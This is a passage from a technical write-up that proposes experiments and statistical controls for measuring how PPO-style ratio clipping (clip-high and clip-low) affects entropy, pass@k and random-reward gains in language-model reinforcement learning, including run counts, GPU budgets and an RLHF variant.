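The published experiment measured the clip's effect on entropy but not which tokens lost their gradients. To measure this, the trainer can sort the clipped tokens into bands by their old probability, with boundaries at, say, 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.833. Because gradients add across tokens, one extra backward pass per band, with all other tokens masked out, gives the gradient that the clip removed from that band. The log should keep clip-high and clip-low separate and record how many tokens each band contained before clipping. The clip-high entry must be zero above 0.833, so a nonzero value there indicates a bug in the code.

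If the headroom argument is right, most of the gradient that clip-high removes should come from the lowest-probability bands. Finding this would be only weak support for the argument, because clip-low protects many of the same tokens from suppression. The trainer should also compare the four updated models on fixed text and measure how much probability each band gained or lost across the whole vocabulary, including tokens that the model did not sample.

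#### Does the clip push in a consistent direction?

The same log can help resolve the dispute over random rewards. By the earlier estimate, the clip removes about 8,400 token gradients per batch. After 300 rounds, its effect would be as large as the accumulated noise if 2 percent of the gradients' total length pointed in a common direction.

That common direction would be easy to detect by computing the removed gradients for two separate batches from the same checkpoint and taking their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity would be about 0.77 with a common part of 2 percent and about 0.03 with 0.2 percent. Correlations within a response would add noise and lower both numbers, so the measurement needs many pairs of batches.

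Tests with random rewards are quick to repeat. Generating responses takes much of the time in training, but one stored batch can be reused with a hundred different sets of coin-flip rewards. Repeating the test this way reduces the noise from the rewards, but it is not a substitute for testing on new responses or new checkpoints.

A consistent direction might still be useless for mathematics, so finding one would not prove that clipping improves accuracy. But if the similarity were close to zero across many pairs, it would be hard to argue that the model consistently learns anything from clipping. The experiment should also record the change in the parameters, because AdamW transforms the gradients.

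### Full runs with each clip on and off

Testing effects that build up over hundreds of rounds requires complete training runs. The basic design has eight settings, which are the combinations of clip-high on or off, clip-low on or off, and true or random rewards. The runs with true rewards show whether a side effect found under random rewards also matters in ordinary training.

In the benchmark comparison by Park and colleagues, the setting with neither clip is missing, so the higher pass@32 without clip-high may depend on clip-low remaining active. With all four settings, one can measure the effect of clip-high twice, once with clip-low and once without. Let $Y$ be the outcome, with the first subscript for clip-high and the second for clip-low. The average effect of clip-high is

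$$\tfrac12\big[(Y_{\text{on,on}}-Y_{\text{off,on}})+(Y_{\text{on,off}}-Y_{\text{off,off}})\big]$$

and the difference between the two parentheses shows how much that effect depends on clip-low.

Park and colleagues switched off clip-high by setting $\epsilon_{\text{high}}=\infty$ and clip-low by setting $\epsilon_{\text{low}}=1$, which puts the lower threshold at zero. Anyone who copies this should also switch off dual-clip if their software applies it by default.

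#### One step per batch

The design also needs a control in which the clip cannot act, with one update on each batch of new responses. The control should use the same amount of data and the same number of updates as the run with clipping. Park and colleagues' settings make this easy. They sample eight responses to each of 512 questions and split the 4,096 responses into 16 minibatches of 256, using each response once. The control would sample 32 questions, make one update on their 256 responses, and repeat this 16 times, so that every response comes from the current model.

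To avoid the numerical mismatch in Mao and colleagues' runs, the trainer should compute the old and new probabilities the same way and confirm in the log that every ratio is 1.

If gains under random rewards are as large and frequent in this control as with the clip, the clip is not necessary for them. The control also removes old data, so the runs with several updates and no clip are needed to separate the effect of the clip from that of old data.

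### Controls for step size and entropy

Clipping removes the gradients of some tokens, which usually makes an update smaller. A model trained with clipping may therefore differ from one trained without it only because its weights have changed less. Researchers have to rule this out before they attribute the difference to the particular tokens that were clipped.

One control matches the runs on KL divergence from the starting model. The trainer first runs with the clip and records the divergence at regular intervals on a fixed set of texts. It then runs without the clip and adjusts the learning rate whenever the divergence differs from the recorded values. Scaling down the gradient instead would not work well, because AdamW largely cancels a constant scaling. If the runs no longer differ in entropy or pass@k at equal divergence, the simplest explanation is that the clip caused the original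 difference by limiting how far the model moved.

The drawback of such matching is that a lower learning rate also changes the momentum and how quickly old data become stale. A second control keeps the learning rate but removes gradients at random instead of by ratio. For every clipped token, it removes other tokens with the same sign of advantage until their combined gradient strength, $|r\hat A|(1-\pi)$, is about equal to the clipped token's. If random removal produces the same result as the clip, the choice of tokens doesn't matter. Jin and colleagues used a similar control for Clip-Cov.

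A separate control tests whether clipping affects exploration by changing entropy. Runs with both clips get an entropy bonus, tuned so that their entropy matches that of the runs without clip-high throughout training. If pass@k then rises by the same amount as it does without clip-high, higher entropy is enough to explain the gain. If the runs without clip-high remain better, either it matters which tokens gained probability or the bonus itself did some harm.

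One can also match the models' entropy without new training by sampling from the clipped model at a higher temperature, which flattens its token probabilities, until its entropy equals that of the other model. If this recovers the missing pass@k, the alternative solutions had become less likely in the clipped model but were not lost. Comparing checkpoints that happen to have the same entropy is less reliable, because they may come from different stages of learning.

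### What to measure

**Probability by initial band.** The trainer takes a fixed set of text prefixes and sorts the whole vocabulary after each one by its probability under the starting model $\pi_0$. For a band $B$, the outcome is

$$M_B(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_{s}\ \sum_{a:\,\pi_0(a\mid s)\in B}\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

where $N$ is the number of prefixes. Unlike the average probability of sampled tokens, which Shao and colleagues tracked, this shows whether the tokens that gained were likely to begin with. The prefixes should include some from correct answers that the starting model rarely gives, because a loss of probability matters most there.

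**Entropy.** Park and colleagues average the entropy over the tokens of each response and then over the responses. This average can change partly because the model writes different text, so the comparison should also use fixed prefixes. Mao and colleagues distinguish token entropy from the entropy of whole responses, which is the expected sum of the token entropies. The log should also include response length, because a model with 0.1 nats per token has a response entropy of 100 nats if it writes 1,000 tokens, but only 50 nats if it writes 500.

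**Mean@k and pass@k.** If $p$ is the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, then pass@k for that problem is $1-(1-p)^k$. With exactly 32 attempts, pass@32 is noisy for hard problems. At $p=0.02$, the model has a 48 percent chance of solving the problem at least once, so the recorded score is almost a coin flip. If 10 of the 30 AIME problems are like this, sampling alone gives the benchmark score a standard deviation of about 5 points. With $n$ attempts and $c$ correct answers, a better estimate is

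$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

For such a problem, raising $n$ from 32 to 256 while keeping $k$ at 32 reduces the standard deviation from 0.50 to about 0.15.

One outcome to measure is how often a specific rare behaviour appears. The trainer should choose a behaviour that appears in about 1 percent of responses, such as checking a result by substituting it into the original equation, and fix the rule for recognising it before training starts. Shao and colleagues' code reasoning is a good example of a behaviour that is easy to detect, because a program can recognise Python in a solution. However, code is not rare for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, even before training. About 2,300 responses from each model are enough to detect a rise from 1 to 2 percent with 80 percent power, but this sample size accounts only for the noise from sampling responses.

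A rare behaviour may decline because it leads to wrong answers, not because of clipping. To separate the two, one could first teach the starting model two opening phrases that don't affect the reward, using one in 2 percent of responses and the other in 60 percent, whatever the question. If clipping favours likely behaviour, the common phrase should become more frequent and the rare one less frequent, averaged over many clipped runs, and the shift should be smaller or absent without clipping. Many runs are needed because either phrase can become more common by chance in a single run.

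### Results that would count against each explanation

It is best to write down the predictions before the runs begin, because entropy, mean@k and pass@k can each rise or fall, and it is possible to find an explanation for almost any combination afterwards.

| Explanation | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Clip-high lowers entropy and clip-low raises it | In pretrained models with a dominant token at most positions, either effect is reversed in repeated cloned-state tests |
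| Clipping favours tokens that are already likely | Removing the clip does not increase the share of probability in the lower initial bands, or random removal of gradients has the same effect |
| Clipping causes the gains from random rewards | Gains are equally large and frequent without the clip and with one step per batch |
| The side effects come only from smaller steps | They persist at equal KL divergence from the starting model |
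| Removing clip-high helps exploration by raising entropy | Pass@k stays lower when another method raises entropy by the same amount, without reducing mean@k |
| Clipping prevents collapse | Unclipped runs collapse no more often across several learning rates |

With three runs per setting, an experiment can miss even a fairly large effect, so failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. A null result counts against an explanation only if its confidence interval excludes effects large enough to matter.

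### How many runs are needed?

The averages of Park and colleagues show the problem. With both clips, average pass@32 was 53.5 with a standard deviation of 2.7 across three runs. Without clip-high, it was 58.5 with a standard deviation of 2.6. An unpaired t-test gives

$$t=\frac{58.5-53.5}{\sqrt{2.7^2/3+2.6^2/3}}\approx2.3$$

With four degrees of freedom, the two-sided p-value is about 0.08, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from −1 to +11 points. The data are therefore consistent with both a large benefit and no benefit.

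The difference on AIME 2024 is more convincing by itself. Scores of 38.2 ± 2.5 and 26.3 ± 4.4 give a p-value of about 0.015. But it is the largest difference among four benchmarks, and multiplying the p-value by four to correct for selecting the largest gives 0.06.

#### What pairing can add

Park and colleagues describe their runs as matched. If matched runs share a seed and therefore the order of the questions, one can compare them pair by pair, which removes any variation that the two runs have in common. How much this helps depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the paired scores, which the published averages do not reveal. The standard deviation of the differences is

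$$\sqrt{2.7^2+2.6^2-2\rho\,(2.7)(2.6)}$$

Pairing also reduces the degrees of freedom from four to two, which makes the test stricter. The p-value rises to 0.15 with no correlation, but is 0.08 at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.04 at 0.8. The difference reaches the 5 percent level only if the correlation exceeds about 0.71.

Such a high correlation is doubtful in long runs. Two models that start with the same seed write different responses soon after their updates first differ, so they then train on different data. Pairing helps most in the simulation and the cloned-state test, where the runs have no time to diverge.

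Mao and colleagues use a paired test that doesn't assume the differences are normally distributed. It tries every combination of signs for the paired differences and counts how often the total is at least as large as the observed one. Three pairs give eight combinations, so the two-sided p-value cannot be lower than 0.25. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six pairs.

#### An estimate

The table gives the number of runs needed per setting for an unpaired comparison to have 80 percent power at the 5 percent significance level. The middle column uses the standard deviation across Park and colleagues' runs.

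| True difference in pass@32 | Standard deviation 2.65 | Standard deviation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 6 | 17 |
| 3 points | 14 | 45 |
| 2 points | 29 | 100 |

With three runs per setting, the chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points is only about 40 percent. The last column matters because a standard deviation estimated from so few runs is very uncertain. When the two settings are combined, the 95 percent confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from 1.6 to 7.6 points. The observed difference of 5 points may also be too high, since researchers are more likely to notice and publish a large difference than a small one. It would be safer to plan the number of runs around a difference of 3 points.

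Every run in the four-way design contributes to the estimate of clip-high's average effect, so three runs in each of the four settings give about the same power as comparing six runs with six. Testing whether that effect depends on clip-low would take more runs, about ten per setting to detect a 5-point change in the effect.

One full run took Park and colleagues about 240 H100 GPU-hours. The test would have 12 settings: the eight basic ones, a one-step control for each of the two kinds of reward, and a KL-matched and an entropy-matched control under true rewards. Six runs of each setting would take about 17,000 GPU-hours, and fourteen would take about 40,000. Park and colleagues report roughly 10,000 for all their training runs combined.

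Six runs are unlikely to be enough under random rewards, where averages can depend on a few lucky runs. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, one OLMo-2 checkpoint gained 26.8 points on average because four of its eight runs ended between 59 and 77.5 percent. The share of runs that gain more than 10 points is therefore a useful measure alongside the mean. Distinguishing a share of one in six from one in two takes about 30 runs per setting. Even if none of eight runs gains that much, the true share could be as high as 37 percent. Because they need so many runs, these tests are better suited to small models, with a few runs on larger models to check that the result carries over.

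Standard deviations can also hide collapses. On MATH500, the three runs without clip-high averaged 85.7. Their standard deviation was 11.3 points, compared with 1.2 for the usual clip. A spread that wide suggests that one run did much worse than the others. Researchers should publish every run and count collapses separately, since collapses are the main thing clipping is supposed to prevent.

### Other model families and learned rewards

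Changes to the clip should be tested on diverse models, because more seeds of the same model cannot show whether an effect is general. Shao and colleagues trained models outside the Qwen family with two published methods that need few or no correct labels. Both methods had worked well on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, failed to improve the others. Shao and colleagues recommend testing new rewards on diverse models for this reason.

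Model families can also be expected to differ because the predicted effects on entropy depend on how often one token dominates. Park and colleagues measured this in two large models before any further reinforcement learning. On GSM8K, the most likely token had a probability of at least 0.99 at 84 percent of positions for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, but only 50 percent for Llama3-70B-Instruct. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the figures were 76 and 70 percent. Park and colleagues did find effects in the same direction in smaller Llama models, but the size of the effect could still vary. Analysing three families separately would show whether that size depends on how often one token dominates.

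The experiments on clipping by Park, Chen, Shao, Mao and their colleagues all used rule-based or random rewards, so they do not show whether the side effects are the same in RLHF. The RLHF comparison by Qi and colleagues comes closest to testing this, but it replaced the ratio test with a different measure and did not turn clip-high and clip-low on and off separately.

The signs of the effects might well carry over, because the entropy formula holds for any reward, but their sizes may differ. A reward model gives nearly every response a different score, so the scores in a group are seldom all equal and almost every question contributes a gradient. It may also reward style, which affects word choice throughout a response. In PPO with a value model, tokens in the same response can also have advantages of opposite sign, so different clipping thresholds apply to them.

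An RLHF version of the test could keep the four clip settings and the entropy measurements, but it would need to replace pass@k because most requests have no single correct answer. It would instead score the best of $k$ responses, using human judges or a reward model not used in training. The rare behaviour could be asking a clarifying question. Looser clipping can also speed up over-optimisation, so the comparison should plot these independent scores against KL divergence from the starting model. The test also needs at least two reward models, trained on different preference data, to distinguish an effect of the clip from a peculiarity of one reward model.
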